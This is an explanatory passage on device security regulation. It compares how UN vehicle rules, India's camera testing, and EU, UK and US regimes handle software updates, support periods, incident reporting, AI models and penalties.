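Two United Nations regulations cover cars in the EU and many other countries, though not the US. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to manage security risks throughout a vehicle's life and to report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the carmaker to know which software is in each vehicle, protect updates against tampering, and make sure a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state.

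In the EU, both regulations have applied to all new cars since July 2024. Before changing an AI model that helps steer or brake, the carmaker has to check whether the change affects something the authority approved. If so, the carmaker may need to get the approval extended before sending the update. These steps make dangerous updates less likely but can also delay repairs to a faulty model.

Regulation 155 lists the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle as a threat. A carmaker therefore has a good reason to include model theft in its risk assessment, even though the regulation doesn't mention AI models by name. Most product security laws deal with harm to the user and contain little about copying.

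Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code for testing before selling the cameras there. With this access, independent testers may find driver flaws that outsiders would miss, but a maker can struggle to comply if its chip vendor won't share the code. Some makers also worry that the inspection could expose their trade secrets.

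### How the rules compare

The table leaves out many exceptions. "Models named" means the rule or its official guidance refers specifically to AI models or attacks on them.

| Rule | Devices covered | Minimum support | Reporting deadline | Models named? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected hardware and software, except medical devices and cars | Five years, or the expected period of use if shorter | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | No, but it refers to high-risk AI systems | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
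| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | No fixed period | Usually 15 days for serious incidents, less for the gravest | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches |
| EU radio equipment rules | Internet-connected wireless devices | None | None | No | Set by each country |
| EU smartphone ecodesign rules | Smartphones and tablets | Five years after the maker stops placing the model on the market, if it provides updates | None | No | Set by each country |
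| UK product security regime | Most connected consumer devices, except most computers | None, but the maker must publish a date | None for exploited flaws | No | Up to £10 million or 4% of revenue |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Wireless consumer devices, voluntarily | None, but the maker must publish a date | None | No | Loss of the label |
| US FDA rules | Connected medical devices | No fixed period | Usually 30 days for deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Yes, in guidance | Refusal of approval, or legal action |
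| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Cars and other road vehicles | No fixed period | At least once a year | No, but 155 lists software theft | Loss of approval, and in the EU up to €30,000 per vehicle |

It often makes sense for a maker that sells one camera worldwide to meet the strictest of these rules everywhere, because building separate firmware for each country would cost more than sending the EU's fixes to everyone. The support date is easier to vary, since the maker can keep producing fixes for European customers and stop offering them elsewhere. Buyers outside the EU should therefore check the date for their own country, even if the camera looks identical.
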